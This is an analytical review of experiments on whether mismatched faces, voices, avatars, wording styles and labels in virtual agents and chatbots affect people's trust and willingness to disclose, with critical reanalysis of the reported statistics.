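Sometimes a pleasant manner helps even when it conflicts with bad behaviour. In one trust game, participants punished smiling partners less harshly than neutral ones for letting them down. In another, where artificial agents behaved equally untrustworthily, people trusted those with happy voices more than those with neutral voices. Torre and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. A smile before someone acts can make people hopeful, and some of that goodwill may survive a disappointment, whereas a smile afterwards looks like a reaction to what has just happened. If the same is true of chatbots, a smiling avatar could help when it greets a customer but do harm when it tells them their flight has been cancelled.

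## Does it matter if a human face has a synthetic voice?

In the survival experiments by Torre and colleagues, the virtual man had a computer-generated face and an actor's recorded voice. The researchers were studying his smile, so every participant got this combination. According to Gong and Nass, the combination is a mismatch and should have made people trust him less, whatever his expression.

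An earlier experiment by Kiesler, Sproull and Waters (1996), on whether people cooperate with human-like computers in the prisoner's dilemma, had suggested the same about the opposite combination. Gong and Nass report that its participants judged a real person's face with a synthetic voice more harshly than the synthetic voice alone, so adding a human-like cue apparently made things worse. Gong and Nass attribute this to the mismatch, but people might have disliked that face with any voice. Ruling that out would require testing each face with both kinds of voice.

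### The interview experiment

Gong and Nass did this with 80 students. Their machine-like face was Baldi, the computer-generated head from the system for teaching deaf children to speak, and their machine-like voice came from the Festival speech synthesiser. A drama student provided the human face and voice. A different group of ten men and ten women saw each of the four combinations.

The students thought they were trying out a prototype interviewing system. The talking face began with easy questions on topics such as hobbies, then asked nine intimate ones, including what they felt most guilty about and what bothered them about their best friend. They typed their answers, then completed a questionnaire about whether the interviewer seemed reliable, safe, respectful and likely to keep a confidence. People usually reveal more to someone they trust, so Gong and Nass could use the interview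 answers as a behavioural measure of trust to compare with the questionnaire.

The table averages the results for men and women. The first row shows how well the students thought the face and voice matched, and the last shows how long they spent on each questionnaire item.

| | Real face, real voice | Real face, synthetic voice | Baldi, real voice | Baldi, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated match (out of 10) | 7.35 | 2.66 | 4.09 | 6.95 |
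| Self-reported trust (out of 7) | 4.96 | 4.35 | 4.30 | 4.96 |
| Words per intimate question | 17.7 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Seconds per questionnaire item | 4.24 | 5.14 | 5.09 | 4.19 |

Participants reported as much trust in the fully synthetic interviewer as in the fully human one, and more trust in both than in either mixture of the two. On average, neither the real face nor the real voice raised trust. Consistent interviewers scored 0.64 points higher than mixed ones (d of about 0.8). The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.0 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

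The effect of a mismatched face and voice differed between men and women. Among men, it mainly lowered trust in Baldi, which was 5.06 with the synthetic voice and 4.00 with the real one. Among women, it mainly lowered trust in the real face, which was 5.09 with the real voice and 4.15 with the synthetic one. The other mismatch lowered trust by less than 0.3 points in each case. With ten people in a group, this pattern may be due to chance, but neither sex clearly distrusted both mismatches.

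Self-disclosure shows a different pattern. Students wrote far more for the fully human interviewer than for any other. They wrote about the same amount for the fully synthetic interviewer and the real face with the synthetic voice, and about two fewer words per question for Baldi with the real voice. With 20 people per group, that two-word gap could easily be due to chance. Two coders' ratings of how much each answer revealed followed the same pattern.

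Gong and Nass count the word totals as support for consistency because the interaction between face and voice was highly significant. But an interaction also appears when human-like cues help only in combination, and these averages fit that explanation better. Students may have responded to a convincing video of a person as they would to a person. Their answers were also not much more personal in the matched versions. Coders' intimacy ratings ranged only from about 3.5 to 3.9 out of 7, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.10). So the evidence that people trust a consistently synthetic interviewer more than a mixed one comes from the questionnaire, with little support from what students disclosed.

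Students also took almost a second longer per questionnaire item when the face and voice did not match. When asked, all of them correctly said whether the face and the voice were synthetic or belonged to a real person, so confusion about what was real does not explain the delay. The delay fits Gong and Nass's idea that people have trouble combining conflicting cues into one impression, although it reflects how long students took to answer questions about the interviewer rather than how long they took to perceive it.

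### Attitudes and comprehension

Only the women disliked the mismatched interviewers. Gong and Nass had predicted such a difference because earlier research had found that women pay more attention to nonverbal cues and read them more accurately. The students rated how disconcerting, disturbing and frustrating the talking face was, with scores out of 10 where higher is worse. In a second experiment, 80 new students answered the same questions.

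| | Real face, real voice | Real face, synthetic voice | Baldi, real voice | Baldi, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, first experiment | 2.71 | 6.04 | 5.24 | 4.48 |
| Women, second experiment | 2.90 | 7.22 | 6.01 | 4.96 |
| Men, first experiment | 3.60 | 4.29 | 3.47 | 3.85 |
| Men, second experiment | 3.43 | 4.14 | 3.22 | 4.47 |

In both experiments, women preferred either matched version to either mismatched one. They liked the fully human version best, so they seem to have wanted realism as well as consistency. The mismatch also changed how they judged the face and the voice separately. In the first experiment, women rated the actor's voice 4.44 out of 7 when it came from his own face and 2.92 when it came from Baldi's synthetic face.

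Gong and Nass also tried to show that women reacted more strongly in general. Five measures showed a significant effect only for women, none showed one only for men, and a sign test on this count gave p < 0.05. That test assumes the five measures are independent, but the same 40 women provided all of them, and someone who finds an interviewer disturbing will probably also find it strange. The second experiment is much better evidence because it found the same difference in new participants.

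The second experiment was designed to make the voice matter more. The talking face read five book reviews aloud, each 134 to 193 words long, on a prototype bookselling site. Students could hear each review only once and had no text to follow. The synthetic voice had been easy enough to understand in the interview, where students asked to hear a question again only three times in 1,040. It was much harder to follow for a whole review.

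Consistency made no detectable difference to how well students thought they had understood the reviews. They rated their understanding at about 7.8 out of 10 with the real voice and 5.2 with the synthetic one, and the face made little difference. The real voice also improved their opinion of the reviews and made them more interested in the books. These results support the engineers who choose the best available version of each part.

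People's opinion of a speaker can differ widely from their opinion of what it says. Women who heard Baldi with the real voice rated this mismatched character more unpleasant than other women rated Baldi with the synthetic voice (6.01 against 4.96). But they gave its book reviews 7.02 out of 10, while the women who heard the synthetic voice gave the same reviews 3.08. A shop trying to sell books would have done better with the mismatched character.

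Participants again took longer to judge mismatched versions, at about 5.1 seconds against 4.3 for matched ones. The delay is therefore the best-supported finding for both sexes. The effect on trust has less support because the second experiment did not measure it.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

To make the real face speak with the synthetic voice, Gong and Nass trained the actor to mouth the words in time with the recording, then dubbed the recording over his video. Speech experts thought the lip movements were excellent in all four versions. Gong and Nass didn't ask the students to rate the lip movements, because they believed people could not judge the timing separately from the difference between a real and a synthetic speaker. Miming also differs from talking, so even good miming may look slightly odd.

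Miming alone cannot explain the results, since students trusted Baldi with the real voice just as little. But both mismatched versions fitted a voice to a face it did not come from. In the matched versions, the real face and voice belonged to one man, and Baldi and Festival were parts of one software toolkit. Students may have noticed small flaws in the dubbing rather than a clash between human and machine.

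A researcher could check this by dubbing the actor with another man's real voice. If trust fell as much as it did with the synthetic voice, the problem would be dubbing. Gong and Nass say this combination would seem consistent if the two men were similar and the lip movements were perfect, but they did not test it.

The researchers also used only one face and one voice of each kind, so the results may depend on this particular actor or synthesiser. The sample was so small that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a consistency effect only if the true d was about 0.6 or more, so the observed 0.8 is probably too high. The researchers also had some freedom in how they measured trust. They left out two pairs of adjectives that did not seem to suit a talking face, then used a statistical analysis to choose the six that made up the final score. This is common practice, but it makes a chance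 result a little more likely.

Gong and Nass acknowledge that the interview may have put people on their guard. Its questions about guilty secrets were more personal than what most chatbots ask, so people may have been unusually alert to anything odd.

Animated films don't fit the theory easily. Gong and Nass point out that audiences were happy to hear Cameron Diaz's voice from the computer-generated Princess Fiona in *Shrek*. They suggest that Fiona looks more human than Baldi, that an exaggerated character needs an expressive voice, and that people examine a character less closely when they are being entertained. A simpler explanation may be that people who have watched cartoons since childhood expect drawn faces to have human voices. Some of them may expect the same from a chatbot's avatar.

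### Eeriness and distrust

A mismatch between face and voice can also make a character seem eerie, as the theory of perceptual mismatch predicts. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay cite experiments by Mitchell and colleagues (2011) and by Meah and Moore (2014) in which characters seemed eerier when their faces and voices differed in realism. In MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's own experiment, which used still pictures with no voices, uneven realism had only a small effect.

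They did not ask about trust either. Participants rated how creepy, weird and eerie each picture was, and the closest measure to trust was warmth, such as whether a face looked hostile or friendly. Uneven realism made human faces seem slightly less warm when the eyes and mouth were the more artificial part (d = 0.20), and hardly at all when the skin was (d = 0.05). A friendly look might affect how well-meaning a character seems, but it is little indication of whether the character knows what it is talking about.

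Gong and Nass's results suggest that strangeness and distrust are separate reactions. The men in the interview experiment found the fully synthetic interviewer the strangest of the four, at 5.59 out of 10, and also trusted it the most. The mismatch lowered their trust without making the interviewer seem any stranger or more unpleasant. With only ten men per group, the exact order may not be reliable, but strangeness probably wasn't the main cause of distrust.

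Alipour and colleagues looked for the same connection in the 53 studies they reviewed, few of which involved chatbots or live interaction. In 41 of them, researchers had tested whether the uncanny valley effect was linked to trust or something related, such as credibility or willingness to use the agent. The researchers reported a direct link in 17 studies and no link in 10. In 24, the link was indirect or depended on something else, such as the user's age or the agent's task. These counts add up to more than 41 because some studies reported both a direct and a conditional link.

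These counts may make the link look stronger than it is. The reviewers classified each paper by its own interpretation, and they had doubts about many of the methods. Only seven of the 53 papers justified their sample size with a statistical power calculation. No study measured trust itself through people's behaviour while they interacted with an agent in real time, which is the situation that matters most for chatbots.

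The reviewers consider a series of experiments by Mathur and Reichling (2016) perhaps the strongest evidence for a direct effect. People saw pictures of robot faces and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to the nearly human robots that they also found less likeable. However, the experiments looked at the overall level of human-likeness, and the robots did not speak.

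In other experiments, people found an agent eerie and still accepted what it said. *The doctor's digital double* (2018) had suggested that an eerie virtual doctor might be less credible, leading patients to ignore its advice. Dai and MacDorman tested this again in 2021 with 441 people and five versions of a doctor, ranging from a cartoon to a real man. People found the three-dimensional animation clearly eerier than the cartoon or the real man, but eeriness did not significantly affect how competent they thought the doctor was or whether they intended to follow the advice. A friendly and attentive manner made the doctor seem warmer and made people more willing to comply. Alipour and colleagues note that the study was too small to detect some effects of appearance, so appearance may still matter.

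In two experiments, a mismatch between face and voice damaged people's opinion of the speaker without reducing the effect of the message. In the more directly relevant one, *Uncanny...But Convincing?*, Stein and Ohler (2018) found that a virtual agent was less credible and less attractive, but just as persuasive, when the proportions of its face were inconsistent with the realism of its voice. In the book experiment, women disliked Baldi with a real voice but liked its reviews.

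Another experiment, by Stein and colleagues in 2020, combined different appearances with different kinds of mind. The 134 participants found an agent eerier if it had a human-like body but ran on a simple algorithm. But they were no less interested in using it again, and they thought human-like agents were more useful in general.

Eeriness may also fade quickly. In an experiment by Paetzel and Castellano, 48 people met a robot with an unsettling mixed face. Their discomfort fell after the robot spent two minutes introducing itself, and they rated it as more competent after playing a game with it. Most of the evidence on eerie faces comes from first impressions, so eeriness may be less of a problem than it suggests for an assistant that someone uses every day.

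### Newer faces and voices

The students in Gong and Nass's study could all tell which faces and voices were synthetic. Users today may not be able to. If they cannot hear that a voice is synthetic, pairing it with a human face creates no mismatch for them, and the most obvious version of the problem disappears. Gong and Nass anticipated this in 2007, when they mentioned a newer kind of synthesiser that joined fragments of recorded speech, so that its pronunciation sounded natural even though its rhythm and intonation did not. They left open whether people would treat very human-like synthetic speakers as human.

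Designers can now give any robot or cartoon a natural voice, which creates the opposite mismatch. This pairing scored as poorly on the trust questionnaire as a real face with a synthetic voice. Should a plainly artificial character therefore have a plainly artificial voice?

In *Effect of a virtual agent's appearance and voice on uncanny valley*, Alimardani and colleagues (2024) nearly repeated the interview experiment. Their virtual agent looked either human or robotic and had either a human-like or a robotic voice, and each participant met one of the four combinations. Participants identified emotions with the agent's help. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and by whether people followed the agent's recommendations. A mismatch between appearance and voice affected how human-like the agent seemed but had no significant effect on trust. The researchers suggested that people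 cared more about whether the recommendations were good.

This result weakens the case that mismatched faces and voices generally have a negative effect, especially because the study included a behavioural measure. But it doesn't show that Gong and Nass were wrong, since the study could easily have missed a modest effect and the two tasks called for different kinds of trust. People identifying emotions mainly need to know whether an adviser is competent, and they can partly check its advice against their own judgement. People confessing something need to know whether the listener is safe and discreet, but they can't learn that from the conversation. An odd combination of face and voice may matter more when people have so little other evidence.

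Much of the other recent research varies realism without testing consistency. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025) showed 491 people in Germany a one-minute video in which an AI-generated presenter explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The presenter was a man or a woman and looked either realistic or like a cartoon. The realistic presenters scored higher on all three components of trust, although the researchers had expected the cartoon ones to seem more trustworthy. The effect was largest for benevolence (partial eta squared = 0.041), followed by integrity (0.026) and expertise (0.011).

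All of these videos used a computer-generated voice. If viewers thought it sounded natural, it didn't match the cartoon presenters, so either low realism or inconsistency could have reduced trust in them. Adding versions with an obviously robotic voice would have separated the two explanations. People who want realism would trust the robotic voice less with either kind of presenter, whereas people who want consistency would prefer it for the cartoon.

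Other designs have similar limits. *The Uncanny Effect of Speech* describes an experiment with videos of a real artist and two virtual copies of him or her. The real face had real speech, and each copy had machine-generated speech of matching quality. Because the face and voice became more realistic together, comparing the speaking versions tests the effect of realism, not of consistency. *The Human Takes It All* reports that listeners found more human-like synthetic voices less eerie and more likeable, but they rated the voices without faces.

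These results give designers a reason to use better faces and voices where they can, but little reason to make a clear, natural voice sound more robotic to match a robot avatar. The main evidence for making the voice more robotic is the interview experiment, and the more recent test by Alimardani and colleagues did not reproduce its result for trust. In the book experiment, the natural voice helped even with Baldi's face.

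A natural voice may still clash with a face that hardly moves. Baake and colleagues' realistic presenters scored only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, and the researchers list poor facial expressions among the technical limitations. *Effect of Appearance and Animation Realism on the Perception of Emotionally Expressive Virtual Humans* (2025) reports that virtual people seemed less attractive and less realistic when their faces had the least realistic animation. That study did not vary the voice, but its researchers suggest doing so next. If they also measured trust, they could find out whether a stiff face lowers trust more when the voice is lifelike.

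## Does a text chatbot's avatar need to match its language style?

Many chatbots have no voice or moving face, only text messages beside a small picture. When their cues clash, it is usually because the picture seems human and the wording seems machine-like, or the reverse. Designers can easily change either one if the mismatch does any harm.

### The insomnia experiment

Go and Sundar found that a chatbot with a human-like identity disappoints people if its picture is machine-like. Chen and colleagues asked whether a chatbot's picture and wording could clash in the same way. They recruited 336 people through a Chinese survey platform and kept 248, after removing those who failed an attention check, finished in under three minutes or gave the same answer to every question.

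Each participant watched one of four videos of the chatbot that recommends meditation for insomnia. The chatbot had either a human-looking cartoon avatar or a robot avatar, and its language style was either human-like or mechanical. At one point it asks, "Are you feeling upset due to insomnia?" in the human-like style and "Question confirmation: insomnia made you upset?" in the mechanical one. The instructions that follow are almost the same in both styles, but only the human-like version mentions that meditation may be boring.

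Participants imagined being the user, then rated how willing they would be to tell the chatbot about ten subjects, including their taste in music, their health and their longest relationship. The table shows the average rating out of 7.

| | Human-like style | Mechanical style |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like avatar | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot avatar | 5.08 | 4.47 |

The two matched chatbots averaged 4.92 and the two mismatched ones 4.57, a difference of 0.35 points. Chatbots with human-like wording scored 0.96 points higher than those with mechanical wording. Partial eta squared was 0.019 (small) for the interaction between avatar and language style, and 0.127 (close to large) for language style. The avatar alone made almost no difference.

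In a study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot with a robot avatar scored 0.61 points higher on disclosure with human-like wording than with mechanical wording (p = 0.008), even though the human-like wording did not match the avatar. Making the wording more mechanical to match the avatar would probably make people less willing to confide in the chatbot. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people disclose more to chatbots with consistent cues, and they recommend consistent design.

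Mechanical wording lowered willingness by 1.31 points beside the human-like avatar but by only 0.61 beside the robot, so it seems to do more harm when the chatbot looks human. With human-like wording, the human-like avatar scored 0.28 points higher than the robot (p = 0.23), and with mechanical wording, the robot scored 0.42 points higher (p = 0.065). Both differences favour matching the avatar to the wording, but neither is significant, and the researchers list their hypothesis about the combination as unsupported.

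This pattern could come from a strong preference for friendly wording combined with a weak preference for agreement between cues. It also fits the version of expectancy violations theory in which only bad surprises have an effect. Chen and colleagues favor this kind of explanation, suggesting that mechanical wording might seem dishonest beside a human-like avatar, but they did not measure participants' expectations or how honest participants thought the chatbot was.

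The chatbot's stated identity may also explain the result. Only the mechanical version says that it is a chatbot, so participants may have reacted to the clash between that line and the human-looking picture, and cared little about the style of the other lines.

The interaction may also be hard to reproduce. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.67 points for the advantage of matching the avatar to the language style. Chen and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect nearly twice as large as the one they found. If the true effect is as small as their estimate, an identical experiment would produce a significant result less than 60% of the time.

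The measure closest to trust was perceived security, or how safe participants thought their personal information would be. It averaged about 4.6 with human-like wording and 3.6 with mechanical wording. Matched chatbots scored only 0.2 points higher than mismatched ones, which could easily be chance. The experiment's best evidence for matching is therefore in what people said they would disclose, and there was little sign that matching made them feel safer.

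### Empathic replies from a medical chatbot

A larger interaction between avatar and language style can be even weaker evidence that the two need to match. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (2026), Ouyang, Du and colleagues showed 18 still screens from a medical chatbot to 80 students in Shenzhen. The chatbot's avatar was a photo of a woman, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon. Its replies gave the same medical information either neutrally or with sympathy, such as "It sounds like you may be feeling worried". The students imagined that they were consulting the chatbot and rated each screen for trust and intention to use the chatbot. The table gives average trust out of 7.

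| | Empathic replies | Neutral replies | Gain from empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 6.04 | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Cartoon | 5.14 | 4.28 | 0.86 |
| Abstract icon | 3.73 | 3.19 | 0.54 |

The interaction was significant (p = 0.005, partial eta squared = 0.064). Ouyang and colleagues attribute it to consistency, arguing that trust suffers when a system looks human but speaks like a machine. Yet students trusted the consistently machine-like version, an icon with neutral replies, least of all. They trusted the photo with neutral replies almost two points more. Each human-like cue raised trust on its own and strengthened the effect of the other, so the interaction was not a crossover.

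Even the strengthening may be partly arithmetic. Measured from the lowest possible score of 1, empathy raised trust by 24% with the photo, 26% with the cartoon and 25% with the icon. If empathy raises trust by about a quarter whatever the picture, it will add the most points where trust is already high. Intention to use rose by 1.49, 1.05 and 0.55 points respectively, a steeper pattern than a constant percentage would produce, so the two cues may have reinforced each other on that measure. A crossover would be more convincing because no constant percentage gain can produce one.

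In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, the photo raised trust by about two points compared with the icon, whereas the avatar made almost no difference in Chen and colleagues' insomnia experiment. One likely reason is that each student in the first experiment saw every version, so the changing pictures were hard to miss and students could guess what the researchers were interested in. Chen and colleagues' participants each saw one avatar while watching a conversation unfold beside it. However, Ouyang and colleagues used three similar screens for each combination, so their result depends less on one particular picture.

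The students also wore eye-tracking glasses. If a mismatch between picture and wording takes effort to resolve, we might expect unusual looking patterns on the mismatched screens, just as Gong and Nass's participants took longer to answer questions about mismatched speakers. Ouyang and colleagues tested three measures of looking in each of three areas of the screen, and none of the nine tests found a significant interaction between picture and wording. The photo attracted about three times as many fixations (pauses of the gaze) as the icon, and students spent less time on text beside the photo than on text beside the icon. They spent more time on empathic replies, but those replies also contained extra phrases.

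Eye movements measure effort only indirectly, so the mismatch may still have taken effort. However, they were the only measure that didn't depend on students' opinions, and they didn't support the consistency explanation.

### When wording makes up for a missing picture

The hospital guide experiment in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism* suggests the opposite. Its 103 participants, all users of online medical services in China, watched six videos of about a minute each. The guide appeared as an animated cartoon person, as a still cartoon portrait or without a picture, and its wording was either human-like or machine-like.

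The avatar and wording interacted on only one measure, how likeable, sociable and friendly the guide seemed. With machine-like wording, the still portrait scored 4.52 out of 7 and the version with no picture 4.20. With human-like wording, the two were practically equal, at 5.49 and 5.50, so the wording apparently made up for the missing picture. Human-like wording raised the score most when there was no picture (by 1.30 points) and least beside the animated avatar (by 0.83). In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, empathy helped most beside the most human-like picture.

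A blank space is not really a machine-like picture, though, so the wording had nothing to clash with. This makes the result better evidence of compensation than of tolerance for a mismatch. The researchers also measured trust, but they tested only how it related to participants' other ratings and did not report whether avatar and wording interacted to affect it.

### A live chatbot for Red Bull

Participants in a Taiwanese experiment talked to the chatbot themselves. For *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, Tsai and Chuan (2024) built four versions of a chatbot for the drinks brand Red Bull and had 168 people each chat with one of them for at least three minutes. The chatbot was either Xiao-Luo, with a human name and a cartoon human face, or the Red Bull bot, with a picture of the product. Both introduced themselves as chatbots, so the stated identity didn't vary as it did in the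 insomnia experiment.

Each identity had either sociable or plain wording. The sociable version used emojis, asked how the user's day was going and offered funny memes to users having a bad day. When it failed to understand something, it said it was embarrassed and needed a Red Bull. The plain version was polite but unemotional, and it asked for the user's name but never used it.

The human identity, Xiao-Luo, averaged 3.83 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.33 for the bot, and 3.00 for fun (how exciting and entertaining it was), against 5.53. The effect of wording depended on the identity. Sociable wording raised Xiao-Luo's warmth score from 3.09 to 4.46 but did not significantly change the bot's. It raised the bot's fun score from 5.13 to 5.97 but did not significantly change Xiao-Luo's.

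The most entertaining chatbot was therefore a mismatched one. Tsai and Chuan suggest that people were amused by the contrast between a plain machine identity and very sociable messages. They also think a human face may have raised expectations that a simple scripted chatbot could not meet, while the chatbot with a machine identity could exceed people's low expectations. This would fit expectancy violations theory, but the researchers did not measure expectations.

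The product picture complicates the comparison because it may have improved scores by reminding people of a brand they liked, and it does not suggest a computer program as clearly as a robot does. The result also might not apply to a bank or a clinic, where fewer people want to be entertained. Tsai and Chuan measured warmth, enjoyment and opinions of the brand, so their results do not show which version people would have trusted.

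Their results for liking the brand suggest how matching could affect separate impressions but make little difference overall. In their statistical model, sociable wording improved opinions of Red Bull by making Xiao-Luo seem warmer and by making the bot seem more fun, with similar estimated effects. These estimates rely on correlations between people's ratings, so they are weaker evidence than the experimental comparisons.

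### Null results and possible exceptions

Sah and Peng (2015) varied human-like pictures and human-like language on a health website. According to Chen and colleagues, human-like language led people to disclose more by making the site seem more social. Human-like pictures reduced disclosure by making people more conscious of how they appeared to others. The two cues did not interact. If these effects hold for chatbots, people would disclose the most about their health to a chatbot with mismatched cues: human-like language and no human-like picture. But participants filled in a questionnaire rather than conversing, so there may have been no single character whose picture and words could clash.

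*User-Chatbot Similarity in Communication Style* (2025) also reports a null result, from an experiment on whether it helps if a chatbot's style and avatar resemble the user's own. Neither kind of resemblance had a significant effect. However, similarity between a chatbot and its user is different from consistency among the chatbot's own cues, and a chatbot could have either without the other.

The strongest sign that a mismatch can do harm comes from *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), which tested a scripted counselling chatbot called Cure. Its avatar was either a photo of a woman or a picture of a faceless robotic device. The chatbot presented the same material as plain fact, as something another person had told it, or as its own painful experience. The 193 Korean students in the final sample each held a short counselling session with Cure by choosing prewritten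 replies.

The effect of this self-disclosure on trust depended on the picture (partial eta squared = 0.07). Ratings of the counsellor with the human photo generally rose as it disclosed more. The robotic counsellor was rated highest when it passed on someone else's experience and lower when it claimed the pain as its own. Jang and colleagues measured trust as confidence in the counsellor's ability, which makes this a better test of trust than most of the other text experiments.

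Moderate disclosure made students feel closer to the robotic counsellor than no disclosure did (4.21 against 3.25), and only the deepest disclosure seemed to backfire, so the results still don't show a simple preference for consistency. One problem with the data is that the researchers removed 21 participants from the robotic counsellor's moderate-disclosure group, because many responses had arrived in a short period and those participants differed from the rest of the sample. Removing them may have been right, and the researchers report a separate analysis that includes everyone. But the removal affected the group in which the robotic counsellor did best, and the researchers had not registered their plan in advance.

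*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with results closer to a crossover. People trusted human-like chatbots more when they were warm than when they were competent, and the reverse was true for machine-like chatbots. People want competence from a machine, but few people want to read "Please enter a question". Most experiments on wording have compared a pleasant human-like style with an unpleasant machine-like one, which makes it very hard for the consistently machine-like chatbot to be rated higher. Giving it a brisk, expert style would make the comparison fairer.

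Consistency over time may matter too. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 162 people, participants were less satisfied with a companion chatbot that adapted its language to theirs than with one that kept a steady style (d = 0.35). The researchers think the shifting style made the chatbot seem incoherent. The avatars differed in whether the user had created them, so the experiment can't show whether an avatar needs to match the chatbot's language style.

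### The pattern across experiments

The table compares experiments that paired both a more and a less human-like picture with each of two styles of wording. The cell labels again give the picture first and the wording second, and M includes plain wording. Where an experiment had three kinds of picture, the table uses the most and the least human-like. Tsai and Chuan did not report every average, so the approximate figures come from the averages they did report.

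| Experiment and measure | HH | HM | MH | MM | Matched minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, willingness to disclose | 5.36 | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.47 | 0.35 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, trust | 6.04 | 5.07 | 3.73 | 3.19 | 0.22 |
| *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues*, friendliness | 5.81 | 4.98 | 5.50 | 4.20 | −0.24 |
| Tsai and Chuan, warmth | 4.46 | 3.09 | about 5.3 | about 5.5 | about 0.8 |
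| Tsai and Chuan, enjoyment | about 3.0 | about 3.0 | 5.97 | 5.13 | about −0.4 |

None of these results is a crossover, since in every row at least one mismatched chatbot scores higher than one of the matched ones, and the advantage of matching is sometimes negative. Human-like wording has a more consistent effect than matching. It clearly raises the score on four of the five measures when the picture is human-like, and also on four of the five when the picture is machine-like or absent. In the two exceptions, it makes no significant difference.

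The effect of the avatar varies much more. A human-like avatar had a large positive effect in Shenzhen, almost none in the insomnia experiment and a large negative one in Taiwan. Designers therefore have good reason to write friendly messages whatever the avatar looks like, and less reason to expect any particular avatar to help. If they choose a human face, mechanical wording is a risk, because that combination scored lowest for disclosure and for warmth.

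Chen and colleagues cite a study by Cox and Ooi in which a formal style may have encouraged people to disclose more when the subject was sensitive health information. Someone describing an embarrassing symptom might prefer a chatbot that is formal rather than friendly.

### Imagined conversations

Participants in three of these experiments never talked to the chatbot, so the experiments compared first impressions. The comparisons are fair because participants were either randomly assigned to a version or shown every version.

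People can say they would tell a chatbot about their longest relationship without revealing anything. In real use, they would have to type the answer, and they might wonder why a sleep-advice chatbot needed the information. Chen and colleagues accept that people may respond differently in a real situation. Ouyang and colleagues make a similar point that trusting a medical chatbot may not lead people to rely on it, and that relying on it could be unwise.

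Imagined scenarios could exaggerate the importance of style and consistency, because participants have little else to judge. They cannot find out whether the meditation works or whether the chatbot understands a follow-up question. After looking at the medical screens, some students said in interviews that they would want to know what evidence supported the information and whether they should check it elsewhere.

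Imagined reactions could also understate real ones. Someone who has not slept for three nights might be much more hurt by "Please enter a question" than someone paid to imagine the situation. They might also ignore the avatar, or find a human face with such cold wording especially unpleasant. Ratings of a video cannot show which is more likely.

A better test would recruit people who have trouble sleeping and let them talk to one of the four chatbots. The chatbot could ask optional personal questions, and researchers could count how many people answered and how much they wrote, as Gong and Nass did with their talking faces. Following up a week later would show whether people had tried the meditation, which is a more useful sign of trust than saying they would.

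## What happens when a chatbot does not behave as its label suggests?

A chat window may carry a label such as "chatbot" or "employee". People may expect an employee to pay close attention to what they write and a chatbot to reply with stock phrases, but either expectation can be wrong. Do people trust a chatbot less when its behaviour doesn't fit its label, or does the label itself reduce their trust?

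### Responsiveness in a camera shop

Eun Go and S. Shyam Sundar varied both label and behaviour in *Humanizing chatbots* (2019), an experiment with 141 people. According to Penn State's account of the research, *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, participants imagined buying a digital camera for a friend's birthday and asked for help in an online shop's live chat. A message identified the agent as either a chatbot or a person. The agent had either a human-looking avatar or just a speech bubble, and some participants received more responsive replies than others.

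The two styles differed only in that the more responsive agent repeated part of what the participant had written. If someone wrote that their friend liked hiking, for example, the agent might mention hiking before recommending a camera. A person secretly typed all the replies, so the "chatbot" label was false for everyone who saw it, but no version was affected by software misunderstanding the question.

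When the chatbot's replies were less responsive, people reacted worse to the human-looking avatar than to the speech bubble. According to Sundar, a human appearance leads people to expect a real exchange, so they are disappointed when they don't get one. More responsive replies made up for the speech bubble's lack of a face, and Sundar describes people as "pleasantly surprised" by them.

A preference for consistency would explain why the unresponsive agent did worse with a human face, but not why the responsive agent did well without one, since that is also a mismatch. Expectancy violations theory explains both results, and so does a simpler account in which responsiveness compensates for a machine-like appearance. The university's headline comparison is that people enjoy a responsive chatbot that doesn't look human more than an unresponsive one that does. Both chatbots are mismatched, so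 the comparison doesn't help to choose between these explanations and mainly suggests that responsiveness matters more than appearance.

Participants expected more responsiveness when the label led them to think they were chatting with a person. Go says that after reading either label, "people immediately start expecting certain things." This implies that an inattentive reply would be more disappointing from a supposed human than from a supposed chatbot, but it does not prove that disappointed people give lower ratings. With about 18 people in each of the eight versions, the experiment was also too small to show reliably how label, avatar and responsiveness combine.

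### Expectations or social scripts?

Lew and Walther tested whether people rate the same behaviour differently under different labels. They first asked 97 people in the United States what they would expect from a salesperson and from a chatbot on a shopping website. People expected the salesperson to be more attentive to them as individuals (5.76 out of 7, against 4.26 for the chatbot) and to rely less on scripted replies. They expected the chatbot to reply slightly faster (5.63 against 5.17).

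In the main experiment, 258 other people watched a simulated chat between a customer and a shoe shop's representative, Ro. Ro was labelled either "customer service employee" or "customer service chatbot" and replied after either 8 or 40 seconds. The customer had moved to Singapore and could not find shoes in size 10E. In the more responsive version, Ro mentioned both Singapore and the size when explaining that it couldn't check the stock, while in the less responsive version, Ro said only that it couldn't see the stock for every region.

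The results did not support two predictions of expectancy violations theory. The theory predicts that a responsive chatbot will get higher ratings than an equally responsive human, because only the chatbot exceeds expectations, and that a slow chatbot will get lower ratings than an equally slow human. The table compares average ratings out of 7 between the two labels, and between fast, responsive replies and the other three combinations of speed and responsiveness.

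| | Human label | Chatbot label | Fast and responsive | Other combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.35 | 4.24 | 5.13 | 3.92 to 4.13 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.01 | 4.85 | 5.73 | 4.54 to 4.86 |
| Goodwill | 4.27 | 4.21 | 5.21 | 3.67 to 4.12 |
| Attractiveness as a task partner | 4.24 | 4.09 | 5.19 | 3.72 to 3.89 |
| Social attractiveness | 4.06 | 3.30 | 4.48 | 3.19 to 3.56 |

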